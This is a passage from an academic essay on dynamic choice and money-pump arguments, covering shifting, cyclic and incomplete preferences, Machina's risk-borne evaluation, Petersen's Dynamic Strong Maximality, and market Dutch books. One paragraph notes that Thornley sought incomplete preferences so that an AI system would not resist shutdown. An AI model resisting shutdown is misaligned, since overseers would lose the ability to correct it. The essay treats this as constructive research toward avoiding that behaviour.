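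Jaffray's procedure makes the demand on the later self explicit and allows that self to refuse, but it leaves open where the tolerance comes from. He also assumes that all the selves measure value on the same scale, which the stepping agent's selves need not do. The agent at 1 can say that it loses 2 by stopping, but it cannot tell whether this is more or less than its earlier self stood to gain.

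### Why an earlier verdict should bind

McClennen evaluates whole plans from one standpoint and has that evaluation govern each step. Anyone who evaluates plans this way must explain why the evaluation should matter to an agent who no longer shares it. Suppose two agents are at position 1. The first walked there with a plan to stop. The second was carried there asleep and has since grown used to the place. They have the same options and, apart from the plan, the same preferences. Under resolute choice, the first agent should stop and the second may go on.

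Even if the first agent regarded its plan as a promise, it could release itself, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it, and here they are the same agent. At position 1 it would be glad to do so. McClennen and Gauthier think instead that the agent might feel it owes something to the plan, since without it the agent would still be at 0. This does distinguish the two agents. However, the debt is to an earlier self whose preferences nobody now holds, and a person whose craving would have come anyway has no such debt.

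Thoma suggests a way out in her chapter *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). Decision theorists usually judge an agent's actions by its current preferences. But if the agent has more basic, constant desires, its preferences during a temptation may misrepresent them. The woman who wants another episode may still care more about her work, in which case stopping serves what she wants even now. The plan itself then gives her no reason to stop, and only reminds her of one she already has. If the stepping agent had such a desire, the agent that somebody carried to position 1 would have the same reason to stop there, even though it never made a plan.

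## Letting past choices and past risks count

A defender of resolute choice has to explain why a plan should still matter to an agent that no longer wants what the plan prescribes. Some theorists avoid the question by including the past in how the agent evaluates its options, so that at a later node it prefers what it planned. Its dependence on history helps keep its choices consistent. These theorists have developed this idea for people whose attitudes to risk violate the independence axiom, and a related one for people who cannot rank some of their options.

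### The Allais problem in two stages

Lotito describes the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's (1968) version of the Allais problem. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock you will draw one at random. If it is orange, you get a prize Q, known in advance. If it is white, you choose between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B, a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8.55 you have to announce what you would choose after drawing a white ball. At 9.05, if you have drawn a white ball, you make the choice.

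If Q is $1 million, you face the first of Allais's two problems, in which A guarantees $1 million, while B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million but a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If Q is nothing, you face the second. People commonly pick A in the first and B in the second.

Raiffa asked whether your choice between A and B would depend on Q, and whether your announcement at 8.55 would differ from your choice at 9.05. If you answer no to both questions, you have to choose the same way in both problems, as independence requires, so someone with the common preferences must answer yes to at least one.

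A simple formula produces these preferences. Suppose a woman values a lottery at

V = P(at least $1 million)² + P($5 million)².

A sure $1 million is then worth 1 and a sure $5 million is worth 2. Because of the squares, she loses a lot of value with the first small departure from certainty.

| What she evaluates | Taking the $1 million | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| The choice after a white ball, on its own | 1 | 1.653 |
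| The whole lottery, if Q is $1 million | 1 | 0.990 |
| The whole lottery, if Q is nothing | 0.012 | 0.020 |

At 8.55 she says she will choose A if Q is $1 million and B if Q is nothing. If at 9.05 she considers only what lies ahead, the first row applies and she gambles in either case, so she reverses her preference when Q is $1 million. Someone who would take the sure million in a straight choice reverses when Q is nothing instead. Anyone with Allais's preferences who looks only ahead will therefore abandon the plan in one of the two trees.

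A sophisticated chooser avoids the reversal by announcing B from the start, since she knows she will gamble anyway. When Q is $1 million, this gives her 0.990 instead of 1. In these trees she acts just like someone who maximises expected utility, although she still has Allais's preferences when she makes only a single choice.

### Risks already borne

The reversal depends on the woman ignoring the orange balls at 9.05 because she has drawn a white one. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that she has no reason to ignore them. She has "consumed" the risk she ran, but it can still affect what she wants next. The woman who drank tea in the first period wanted tea in the second, and nobody would advise her to choose her second drink as if she had not had the first.

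In Machina's approach, she evaluates each option at 9.05 together with the branches that chance has closed off. If Z is an option open to her after a white ball, its value is

V(Z, given the risk borne) = V(Q with probability 0.89; Z with probability 0.11).

She used the function on the right at 8.55, and she now applies it to the same lotteries. If Q is $1 million, she again compares 1 with 0.990 and takes the million. More generally, the formula includes every forgone outcome at its original probability, so her ranking of the options cannot change between the announcement and the choice. She answers yes to Raiffa's first question and no to his second.

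Lotito considers this approach substantially equivalent to resolute choice, and the two recommend the same actions here. But Machina's agent wants the sure million at 9.05, given the risk she has run, so she has no contrary preference to overcome. She gives up separability, since she would gamble if a stranger offered her the same two options in the street.

Her choice now depends on when her history begins. If she counts from 8.55 she takes the million, and if she counts from 9.05 she gambles. She also ran risks on the way to the urn, and others before that. Hammond's worry that something precedes every decision tree therefore matters in theory as well as in practice, because a theorist who starts the tree at a different point may give her different advice. Machina's agent could include every risk of her life, which would give her a definite answer in principle, but no adviser could work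 it out.

The deeper disagreement is over why she cares about certainty. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that losses in dynamic choice prove such preferences irrational. If a person's attitudes to lotteries are part of what she ultimately values, judging her only by the money she ends up with leaves out something she wanted. If they matter only as a guide to good outcomes, she can avoid the losses without adopting separable preferences. The dilemma allows her to use Machina's formula, but it does not show that she must.

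### One treat and two children

Machina's best-known example involves fairness. As Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing one of them. The coin comes up heads, so Abigail should get the treat.

Suppose the mother values a procedure at 4p(1 − p), where p is Abigail's chance of getting the treat. A coin toss is worth 1, and choosing a child directly is worth 0. If Abigail wins the toss and the mother considers only what happens next, giving Abigail the treat is worth 0 and tossing again is worth 1, so the mother will have to agree if Benjamin asks for another toss. Abigail can do the same if he wins, so neither child ever gets the treat.

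The mother can avoid this by still counting the branch that didn't happen, in which the coin came up tails and Benjamin won. If she gives Abigail the treat after heads, Abigail's overall chance was ½, which is worth 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. If she tosses again after heads, but would have accepted tails, Abigail's overall chance is only ¼, which is worth 4 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.75. If she gives Benjamin the treat after heads, Abigail never had a chance, which is worth 0. The first option is worth the most, so the mother gives Abigail the treat.

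Gustafsson agrees that the mother should do this, but denies that she has to consider parts of the tree she can no longer reach. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail would be fair and giving it to Benjamin would be unfair. The toss has therefore affected which outcomes she can now bring about, and she can compare her remaining options without the formula.

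The mother should do the same thing on either account, so it makes little difference which one she accepts. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate over dynamic inconsistency has mostly concerned aversion to risk and to unknown odds, although similar considerations apply to fairness. But the analogy is less helpful to the woman at the urn. Benjamin has less to complain about because he had a real chance of the treat, but nobody has a claim on her to take the million. She can say only that if she gambles and loses when Q is $1 million, she will have given up money that was hers whichever ball she drew, whereas when Q is nothing, she was lucky to get the offer at all. Whether she may treat those as different losses depends on how finely a rational person may distinguish outcomes.

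### Abraham at the mountain

Past choices can also guide a person who has no preference between the options. John Broome describes such a person in *Are Intentions Reasons? And How Should We Cope with Incommensurable Values?* (2001). God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving his son, but he doesn't regard them as equally good either, because a slight improvement in one would not settle the matter. He may refuse at home, or set out and decide again at the mountain. If he turns back there, Isaac will live but will have lost trust in his father, so turning back is worse than refusing at home.

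| Outcome | Compared with refusing at home | Compared with obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at home | – | unranked |
| Set out, then turn back | worse | unranked |
| Set out and obey | unranked | – |

Abraham is in the same position as the woman who turned down a doctor's job and then took it at lower pay. He can set out and then turn back without going against his preferences in either choice, yet he ends up with something worse than he could have had at the start.

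He can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one he passed up. This rule excludes turning back at the mountain, because he passed up the better option of refusing at home. He can still refuse at the start, or set out and obey. To follow the rule, he only needs to remember the options he has turned down.

It also has the disturbing result that Abraham, once he sets out, must kill his son because he could earlier have refused to go. Suppose someone else had forced another father to make the same journey, with the same damage to his son's trust. That father may turn back, because he never passed up a chance to refuse. Many readers will think Abraham may turn back too, and that his mistake was to set out.

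Gustafsson defends that diagnosis for trees of this shape. If a person takes both steps and regrets the result, he should regret the first step, because at the second he only declined something he did not prefer. Whether the first step was rational cannot depend on what he does later. Gustafsson concludes that taking the first step is irrational, even for someone who is certain he will not turn back. If Abraham follows this rule, he stays at home and does not need to remember anything.

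### When precaution costs money

Precaution works in Abraham's tree, but Gustafsson constructs a longer one in which it causes the loss. Take again the woman who cannot rank medicine against music, and suppose that a few hundred dollars in pay would not settle the matter. She already has a doctor's job. She will receive these offers in order, and accepting one ends the process:

1. the doctor's job at $100 less;
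2. the doctor's job at $200 less;
3. a job as a musician;
4. the musician's job at $100 less.

If she declines all four, she keeps the doctor's job at full pay. She knows all this in advance.

Suppose she ignores the past and works back from the end. At the fourth offer she might accept or decline, because she cannot rank the two jobs. At the third she accepts out of caution, since declining could leave her with the same musician's job at lower pay and could not lead to anything she prefers. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between medicine at $200 less and music at full pay, so she might do either. At the first, declining might cost her $200, and she does not expect it to lead to anything she prefers to the job at $100 less, so she accepts and pays $100 for a job she already had.

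Memory prevents this problem. By the fourth offer she has passed up music at full pay, so she will not take it at $100 less. If she declines the third offer, she will therefore keep the doctor's job at full pay. She also won't accept the second offer after declining the first. She can therefore decline the first offer and still end up with either job at full pay.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed this rule as a reply to Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences must be complete. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he points out that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions. He thinks one crucial assumption, separability, is likely to be false. Under separability, the offers the woman has declined cannot affect her choice. Following the rule never requires her to choose an option she ranks below another still open to her, as long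 as her preferences stay the same and contain no cycles.

### What the formal results establish

Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Thornley hoped to use gaps in preferences to design an AI system that would not resist being shut down. Petersen was responding to critics who objected that such gaps would make the system accept needless losses.

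Petersen's rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent first discards any plan that it now thinks worse than another, along with any plan that it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. It then rules out any remaining plan that it earlier ranked below another remaining plan. It may carry out any plan that passes both stages. Past rankings only narrow the choice among plans that pass the first stage, so they can never make the agent choose a plan that it now thinks worse than another.

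The main assumption is that preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For example, the agent cannot find x at least as good as y, y at least as good as z, and z strictly better than x. Preferences that meet this condition need not be complete or even transitive. Petersen proves that without chance events, an agent that follows the rule will never end up with something worse than another available plan would have given it. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and no unacceptable plan becomes acceptable later.

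For naive choice, the result extends to trees with chance events if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule works without this restriction when combined with backward induction. Petersen shows that an agent can still lose out if it combines backward induction with only the first stage of the rule, without the memory component.

These theorems refute the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences must suffer such losses. They do not show that rationality requires the rule, or that every agent with gaps will follow it.

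John Wentworth raised a different doubt in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He suggested that an agent that picks one plan at the start and sticks to it may as well have complete preferences from then on. Petersen replied that choosing an option does not establish a preference for it. An agent that picks music over two doctor's jobs today might pick the better-paid doctor's job if it faced the same three options again. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it still does not prefer hay to water.

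This reply is convincing for someone who wants to know what the agent prefers, but it matters less to someone who, like Wentworth, cares only about what the agent will do during the rest of the tree. Petersen also considers agents that come across options they had never thought of. Their past choices may then settle some comparisons, but Petersen proves that some options will always remain unranked.

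### How finely to describe outcomes

The mother could appeal to fairness because a fair result differs from an unfair one. But Hammond's critics pointed out that an agent can defend any choice if it may distinguish outcomes however it likes. To prevent this, Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's version requires an agent to treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them.

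Gustafsson applies his principle to an example of Broome's. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but the man explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. His ranking from best to worst is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward, which contains no cycle.

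Gustafsson's view allows him to care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was an option. Suppose he has already proved his courage this year, so staying at home would not be cowardly whatever the alternative. If he would still rather go mountaineering than stay at home, his preferences are cyclic again, and he can no longer explain the cycle away.

Such a limit requires a view about what people may reasonably care about. Broome accepts this, because without some restriction the requirements of rationality would have no force. The mother passes the test easily. The woman at the urn passes only if it is reasonable to mind losing a million dollars more when the money was assured from the beginning, which is nearly the point she and her critics dispute. Under the principle, she has to identify what she cares about, but the principle cannot by itself establish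 whether she is entitled to care about it.

The rule for incomplete preferences does not depend on this dispute. It uses the past to choose among the jobs the woman cannot rank, without changing how those jobs are described. A critic of the rule therefore has to argue that the offers she declined should not influence her choice, and cannot object that she has invented an outcome called "the musician's job, after declining better pay".

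### The charge of honouring sunk costs

Gustafsson makes that argument, and he again objects, as he did to resolute agents, that this honours sunk costs. Someone who sits through a play she dislikes because the ticket was expensive is making a mistake, since leaving would not cost her any more. In Gustafsson's view, letting a declined offer rule out a present one is the same kind of mistake.

The theatregoer wants to leave, so she acts against her preference if she stays because of money she has already spent, whereas the woman with the job offers has no preference between the doctor's job and the lower-paid musician's job. If she may decide by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why she may not decide by remembering what she turned down. The rule is therefore permissible, and she can avoid the loss by following it. Showing that she would be irrational to break it would take a further argument,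 and Gustafsson has a stronger case for rejecting that claim.

Machina's formula is more vulnerable to the sunk-cost charge because it can change what the agent prefers at the node. Machina defended it, but Gustafsson thinks the defense showed only that earlier choices can affect the value of present options, not that rejected alternatives can. For example, a large lunch makes dinner less attractive only if one ate it.

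The woman at the urn, however, had an 89 per cent chance of the prize for an orange ball and missed it by drawing a white ball, not by declining it. The question is whether running a risk is more like eating the lunch or declining it. For Benjamin it is like eating the lunch, because having had a chance is part of how his mother treated him. The woman can say that she cares about the whole range of things that might have happened to her, and that her choice after a white ball is one part of that range. Someone who cares only about what actually happens will not share this concern, but the woman has not confused a past expense with a future one.

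### Why memory does not stop the walk

Both approaches keep the agent's original evaluation. Machina's agent applies the same function V at 8.55 and 9.05, and Petersen assumes in some proofs that preferences stay the same from node to node. The stepping agent's ranking changes every time it moves, so remembering its past has a different effect.

At position 1, the agent has passed up staying at 0. By its present ranking, staying at 0 is worth −8, stopping at 1 is worth 0, and going on to 2 is worth 2. The rule against taking anything worse than an option it passed up therefore lets it go on. The same thing happens at 2 and 3, because the agent always ranks the positions it has left behind below the next one, so it can end at position 4 even if it remembers every option it declined.

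Petersen's rule does not help a naive stepping agent either. At position 1, the only acceptable plan is to go to position 2 and stop. The agent has no tie to break, so it never uses its earlier ranking.

If the agent instead made the same comparison by its ranking from position 0, staying at 0 would be worth 0 and ending at 2 would be worth −2, so the rule would forbid the second step and the agent would stop at 1. But it would then be letting its first ranking override its present one, as a resolute agent does.

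The same limit applies to the urn example. Suppose that drawing a white ball makes the woman bolder, so that she no longer squares the probabilities in her formula. She remembers the orange balls and includes their 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Taking the million is still worth 1, but gambling is now worth 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. So she gambles, contrary to her announcement, even though her calculation leaves nothing out.

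## Whether shifting preferences can be exploited by a money pump

The stepping agent's preferences shift even if it remembers everything, so other people may be able to profit from the shifts. A money pump is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, through which it pays for something it could have kept for free. Many philosophers and economists take vulnerability to a money pump as evidence of irrational preferences. But the best-known pumps work on preferences that form a cycle and never change, and adapting them to shifting preferences takes some work.

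### The pump for cyclic preferences

The argument goes back to an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it as a story about a job candidate. He has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the dean could instead give him an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than rank. The dean charges him $20 for each of three exchanges: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The candidate ends up with his original offer and is $60 poorer.

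This proves little if the candidate didn't know what was coming, since anyone can lose money to someone better informed. Suppose the dean announces all three exchanges at the start. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the candidate could then see where they lead and refuse to go along. Backward induction confirms this. At the last exchange he would pay to get A back, so accepting the second would leave him with A and $60 poorer. He would rather keep C and be only $20 poorer, so he refuses the second exchange. He therefore makes only the first exchange, paying $20 for C, which he prefers to A.

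Rabinowicz showed in 1997 that a more persistent dean can exploit even a candidate with this foresight. The dean now makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the candidate refuses. The candidate will accept whatever exchange is available in the last round, because nothing comes after it. Refusing in an earlier round only means that he will make one fewer exchange by the end. At the start, he therefore compares making three exchanges, which leaves him with A and $60 poorer, with making two, which leaves him with B and $40 poorer. He prefers A even at the extra $20, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies in the second round, so he pays for all three exchanges even though he foresees the result.

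Critics of backward induction can still object to one step. The candidate has to predict how he would behave after refusing the first offer, although by his own reasoning that refusal would be irrational. It isn't obvious that he should trust himself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty by asking for the payment first. The candidate starts with A, and accepting any of these offers ends the process:

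1. keep A, but pay $20;
2. exchange A for B at no charge;
3. exchange A for C at no charge.

He would accept the third offer, since he prefers C to A. Declining the second would therefore lead to C, so he would accept the second and take B. Declining the first would lead to B, and he would rather pay $20 to keep A. He therefore pays $20 to keep a job he could have kept for nothing by declining every offer.

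Each move that backward induction recommends here ends the series of offers, so the argument needs only a weak assumption about trust. Suppose that declining the first offer were rational. The candidate would then still be rational at the second offer and would take B, so declining the first offer would be a mistake after all. A longer version of the pump starts with a price above a million dollars and lowers it by one cent with each offer. It works on anyone whose cyclic preferences are never reversed by a difference of one cent.

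Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that the candidate's preferences are stable, and *Money-Pump Arguments* holds preferences constant within each decision tree. The pumps exploit a loop in a single ranking. None of the stepping agent's five rankings contains a loop, so a pump for that agent would have to exploit differences between the rankings.

### Pumping a naive agent

A preference reversal can cost a naive agent money. On Monday, a woman has a ticket to Saturday's play but would rather go to Saturday's concert, so she pays a dealer $2 to swap tickets. During the week she hears the band on the radio so often that she tires of it. On Friday she pays the dealer another $2 to swap back. She now has the ticket she started with and is $4 poorer.

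Her preference about the concert changes between Monday and Friday, but on both days she would rather see the play for free than for $4. By either day's ranking, she therefore ends up worse off than if she had refused both exchanges. Elga and Gustafsson describe a money pump of the same form that works on both naive and myopic choosers.

The pump works only if she consumes nothing between the two trades. If she had paid to move from the country to the seaside, spent a happy year there and then paid to move back, she would have got a year by the sea for her money. She might like variety, and the removal firm would not have exploited her.

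The shift also has to turn the agent against what she has just acquired. Her taste changed in this way, so she was willing to pay for the return trade. The dealer can profit a second time only if her taste changes again, whereas the dean can keep charging a myopic candidate for as long as his preferences stay the same. The mug experiments suggest that many shifts instead make people value what they acquire more. A dealer cannot easily pump someone who becomes attached to whatever she buys, because she will refuse to trade it back.

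Foresight protects the theatregoer as it first protected the candidate. If she knows on Monday that she will want the play by Friday, she can see that the two exchanges would cost $4 and achieve nothing, so she keeps her ticket. Her loss without foresight might therefore be evidence against naive choice rather than against shifting preferences. To show that the shift itself is at fault, a money pump would have to work on a sophisticated agent.

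### Paying to avoid a later choice

Elga and Gustafsson provide a money pump for people who dislike betting at unknown odds. The first stage shows that these people's preferences reverse, and the second turns the reversal into a loss.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A coin ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and an urn ticket pays $100 if the ball is red. A woman values the coin ticket at $45 and the urn ticket at $40, because she knows the odds for the coin but not for the urn. For the same reason, she would prefer a bet on tails to a bet on black.

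Before she sees either result, an announcer tells her whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, the two tickets pay the same, so she has no reason to prefer one. If they don't match, the result is either heads and black or tails and red. Exactly one of her tickets wins, and if she treats the two colours alike, she has no reason to think it is the coin ticket. She therefore knows in advance that she will no longer prefer the coin ticket, whatever the announcer says.

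The proof does not depend on her treating the colours alike. Suppose that, after hearing that the results don't match, she would still prefer the bet on heads to the bet on red. When the results don't match, the bets on heads and black pay the same, as do the bets on red and tails, so she would also prefer the bet on black to the bet on tails. If the results do match, the bets on black and tails pay the same. Whatever she hears, then, she will find the bet on black at least as good as the bet on tails, although beforehand she preferred tails. Her preference must therefore reverse for at least one of the two pairs of bets.

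For the second stage, she holds a coin ticket that carries a $1 fee. She has two options:

- She can pay a further $1 now and settle the matter, which leaves her with the coin ticket at a total cost of $2.
- She can wait for the announcement and then either keep the coin ticket with its $1 fee or exchange it for an urn ticket with no fee.

After the announcement she will consider the tickets equally good, so she will choose the one without a fee. She foresees this, so she regards waiting as a way of getting the urn ticket, which is now worth $40 to her. The coin ticket at a cost of $2 is worth $43, so she pays the extra dollar. If she had declined every exchange, she would have had the same ticket for a dollar less.

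Like the upfront pump, this argument requires only the weak form of backward induction, because paying at once ends the process. It also assumes that possibilities ruled out by the evidence no longer affect her choice, which someone who counts past risks, as Machina does, would reject. But it involves no change of taste, because Elga and Gustafsson assume that her preferences over outcomes stay the same. She wants the $100 just as much after the announcement as before it, and only her preference between the bets changes.

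### Exploitation or a fair price

The second stage works whatever causes the reversal, so Elga and Gustafsson's tree can be extended to an agent whose tastes shift. Their proof does not cover this case, because their agent's reversal comes from what she learns.

Suppose that on Monday the theatregoer holds a concert ticket and values the concert at $10 more than the play. She knows that by Friday she will prefer the play. A dealer tells her that on Friday he will offer to exchange her ticket for a play ticket at no charge, unless she pays him $2 now to withdraw the offer. She expects to accept the exchange on Friday, so on Monday she is choosing between the play and the concert at a cost of $2, and she pays. She could have gone to the concert without paying the dealer by declining the exchange on Friday, as a resolute agent would have done.

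The payment looks like exploitation because, on either day, she would rather go to the concert without paying $2 than go after paying it. The dealer has also made her worse off than if he had stayed away, since the $2 buys her protection from a temptation he created. She already had the ticket and nobody else was offering to exchange it, so without him she would have gone to the concert and kept the $2.

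The temptation could instead come from a box office that exchanges tickets free of charge for everybody, while a friend offers to lock up her ticket until Saturday for $2. She faces the same decision tree and makes the same payment, but this time she would have ended up at the play without the friend's help. By her Monday ranking, she pays $2 for a service worth $10. That may be a high price for a small favour, but she wanted the service. Her Friday self will object to having the ticket locked up, and would object even if the friend had charged nothing.

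So the same tree can describe an extortionate offer or a useful service, depending on what would have happened without the seller. The stepping agent's contract is a useful service, like the friend's, because the positions exist whether or not anyone sells contracts, and even at a price of 1.90 the agent does better with a contract than without one.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz draw a similar distinction when discussing a money pump by the philosopher John Cantwell. In Cantwell's decision tree, an agent with cyclic preferences always ends up paying for an option it could have had for free, but this need not be the option it started with. They do not regard this as a clear case of exploitation, because the agent may end up better off than before and it is not certain that anyone has profited at its expense. By that standard, a stepping agent that starts at 0 and pays to end at 1 has overpaid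 but has not been money-pumped.

A defender of Gustafsson might reply that his argument targets the structure of the candidate's preferences, which prevents the candidate from getting the free outcome, rather than the payment. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he accepts that the first choice in the upfront pump is sensible given those preferences. This reply applies in part to the theatregoer. An agent with one steady ranking would have kept both the concert ticket and the $2, so the reversal does cause a loss, whoever receives the money. But the candidate's loop belongs to a single ranking that he holds throughout. The theatregoer has one sensible ranking on Monday and another on Friday, and the loss comes from having to act on both.

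### A slide with no way back

The stepping agent moves from position 0 to position 4 without ever wanting to return. At position 4, it values going back to the start at −68, so it won't pay to return, and anyone who wanted it to go back would have to pay it more than 68. The agent therefore never completes a cycle, and nobody can sell it the same step twice.

A seller can still charge for every step. Suppose one unit of money is worth one unit of value at every position, and each step costs 1.90. From any position, a naive agent expects to gain 2 by moving one place and stopping, so it pays. After four steps it has spent 7.60. The table shows how the agent would compare this result with never having set out.

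| Judged from position | Staying at 0 and paying nothing | Ending at 4 after paying 7.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −35.6 |
| 1 | −8 | −19.6 |
| 2 | −22 | −9.6 |
| 3 | −42 | −5.6 |
| 4 | −68 | −7.6 |

The agent would condemn the whole transaction from positions 0 and 1 but approve of it from positions 2, 3 and 4. At the end, it would consider 7.60 a small price for getting away from position 0. The theatregoer had lost $4 according to both of her rankings, but the only conclusion common to all the stepping agent's rankings is that the same walk would have been better without paying the seller.

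Despite this difference, a slide can cost the agent as much as a cycle. If the walk had a hundred steps, a naive agent would pay 190 for it, and if it had no end, the seller could take everything the agent owned. The agent would never return to a position it had left, and at the moment of each purchase it would prefer buying to keeping its money. From the purchases alone, an outsider could not tell it apart from a person who grows steadily more interested in wine and spends more on it every year.

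A sophisticated agent still stays at 0 in the four-step walk, so the seller earns nothing. With five steps available, it stops at 1 and the seller earns 1.90. The agent doesn't end up below its starting point by its original ranking in either case, because it can stop for good at the first node. The theatregoer who paid the dealer on Monday couldn't do that, because the dealer would come back on Friday whatever she did.

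The preferences of Hammond's addict also shift in one direction without returning. A dealer can charge him for the first dose and then for later ones, but he will not pay to undo his addiction if he prefers it. Someone who sold both the drug and a treatment could charge him repeatedly if the treatment restored his original ranking, including his belief that he could take the drug and stop, and if he were willing to pay for the treatment at some stage of his addiction. But he would also have consumed the drug in each cycle, so we would have to decide whether that benefited him before calling the sequence a pure loss.

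### What competition prevents

In economics, a Dutch book is a series of trades that leaves a person with strictly less than she started with. Markets can rule out such losses even for people whose preferences shift, but the dean and the ticket dealer have no competitors.

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) shows how this works for a consumer who, like the one with 12 units to divide, gives all later consumption half weight. Her income is 3 units on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. She is naive, and on each of the first two days she gets an offer just good enough for her to accept.

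| Stage | Only one trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Income on the three days | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day she wants to balance consumption between the second and third days, and the single trader charges her for the exchange. On the second day she wants to consume more immediately, and the trader charges her to reverse the exchange. She ends up with less on every day, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit. When traders compete, they undercut one another until she can exchange units one for one. She still changes her mind, but the second trade undoes the first. If she were sophisticated, even a single trader could not profit, because she would foresee the second trade and accept only an offer that left her with at least 3, 2 and 1 units on the three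 days.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in trades that strictly reduce what she has, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), they also say that if trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge how they will behave. A naive consumer would pay for two trades and end up where she began, much as the theatregoer paid $2 each way.

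Competition does not prevent other kinds of harm. Laibson changes the consumer's income to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 and makes her sophisticated. By her first-day ranking, consuming this income as it arrives is worth about 1.47. But she knows that if she does nothing on the first day, she will trade on the second day and turn her remaining 3.5 units into about 2.33 and 1.17, which lowers the value to about 1.42. She does better by consuming 3 units on the first day, which leads to 3, 2 and 1. That is worth about 1.45, still less than consuming her income as it arrives.

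Her total consumption is still 6 units, so this is not a Dutch book. Yet she is worse off on the first day than if the market had been closed, and also worse off by her second- and third-day rankings. Laibson suggests that she could buy a binding contract, provided that she sees the problem and that no third party will later help her get out of the contract.

### When past consumption matters

The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that each ranking is based on a sum with one term per period, and each term depends only on what the person consumes in that period. Tastes that depend on history usually break this condition. The coffee and tea drinker's preferences break it, even though her plans are consistent.

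Selden and Wei present a counterexample that Laibson and Yariv constructed themselves. A consumer lives for three periods and consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃ in them. Her first ranking is c₃, so at the start she cares only about the last period. Her second ranking is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. For some endowments and equilibrium prices, a sophisticated consumer with these rankings ends up with consumption worth less than her endowment.

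A calculation shows why she would give anything up. Suppose α is ½, her wealth is 3, and a unit of consumption costs 1 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. These prices keep the sums simple.

| What she does in the first period | Second-period consumption | Third-period consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Saves everything | 1 | 1 |
| Consumes 1.5 and saves 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gives away 1.5 and saves 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

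In the second period, she will pay for third-period consumption only until the sum c₁ + ½c₂ + c₃ reaches 1.5. Beyond that point she spends on c₂, which adds to the sum and further reduces how much c₃ she wants. At the start, she therefore does not want her later self to be rich. Consuming the surplus immediately would not help, because past consumption counts towards the same sum and would leave her with no third-period consumption. Her best choice is to give away half of her wealth.

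She loses 1.5 even though she predicts everything correctly and prices are fixed. But she gives the money away to control what she will do later, which raises the same question as the theatregoer's $2. By her first ranking, making herself poorer is an effective way to precommit. If someone is there to collect the money, he has not deceived her or created the problem.

Without separable preferences, an equilibrium may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal (2009), in *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an economy with one representative consumer, who owns an asset that pays 1 unit of consumption in each of three periods. Over some range, the more of the asset she carries into the second period, the less she will then keep for the third. If the third period matters enough to her at the start, she never wants to carry the whole asset forward,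 whatever its price in the first period. The market therefore cannot clear, so a theorem about what happens in equilibrium cannot show that she is safe from a money pump.

Selden and Wei offer a different condition under which it does. Let the first and second rankings be

f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃),

where all the functions are increasing and g is positive. Past consumption may now affect later tastes, but only by multiplying both later quantities by the same factor, g(c₁). How much she consumes in the first period then does not depend on how she will divide the rest. A naive consumer and a sophisticated one make the same purchases at any prices, and both behave as if they had used the second of these functions from the beginning. Since that function always favours more consumption, she spends her whole budget and gives nothing away. Selden and Wei prove that if all consumers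 have preferences of this kind and expect the right prices, there is a competitive equilibrium without Dutch books. They prove the same for a second family of preferences, with a quasilinear form.

Laibson's consumer with 3, 2 and 1 units satisfies the condition. In a market she behaves like someone with the unchanging utility function

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃,

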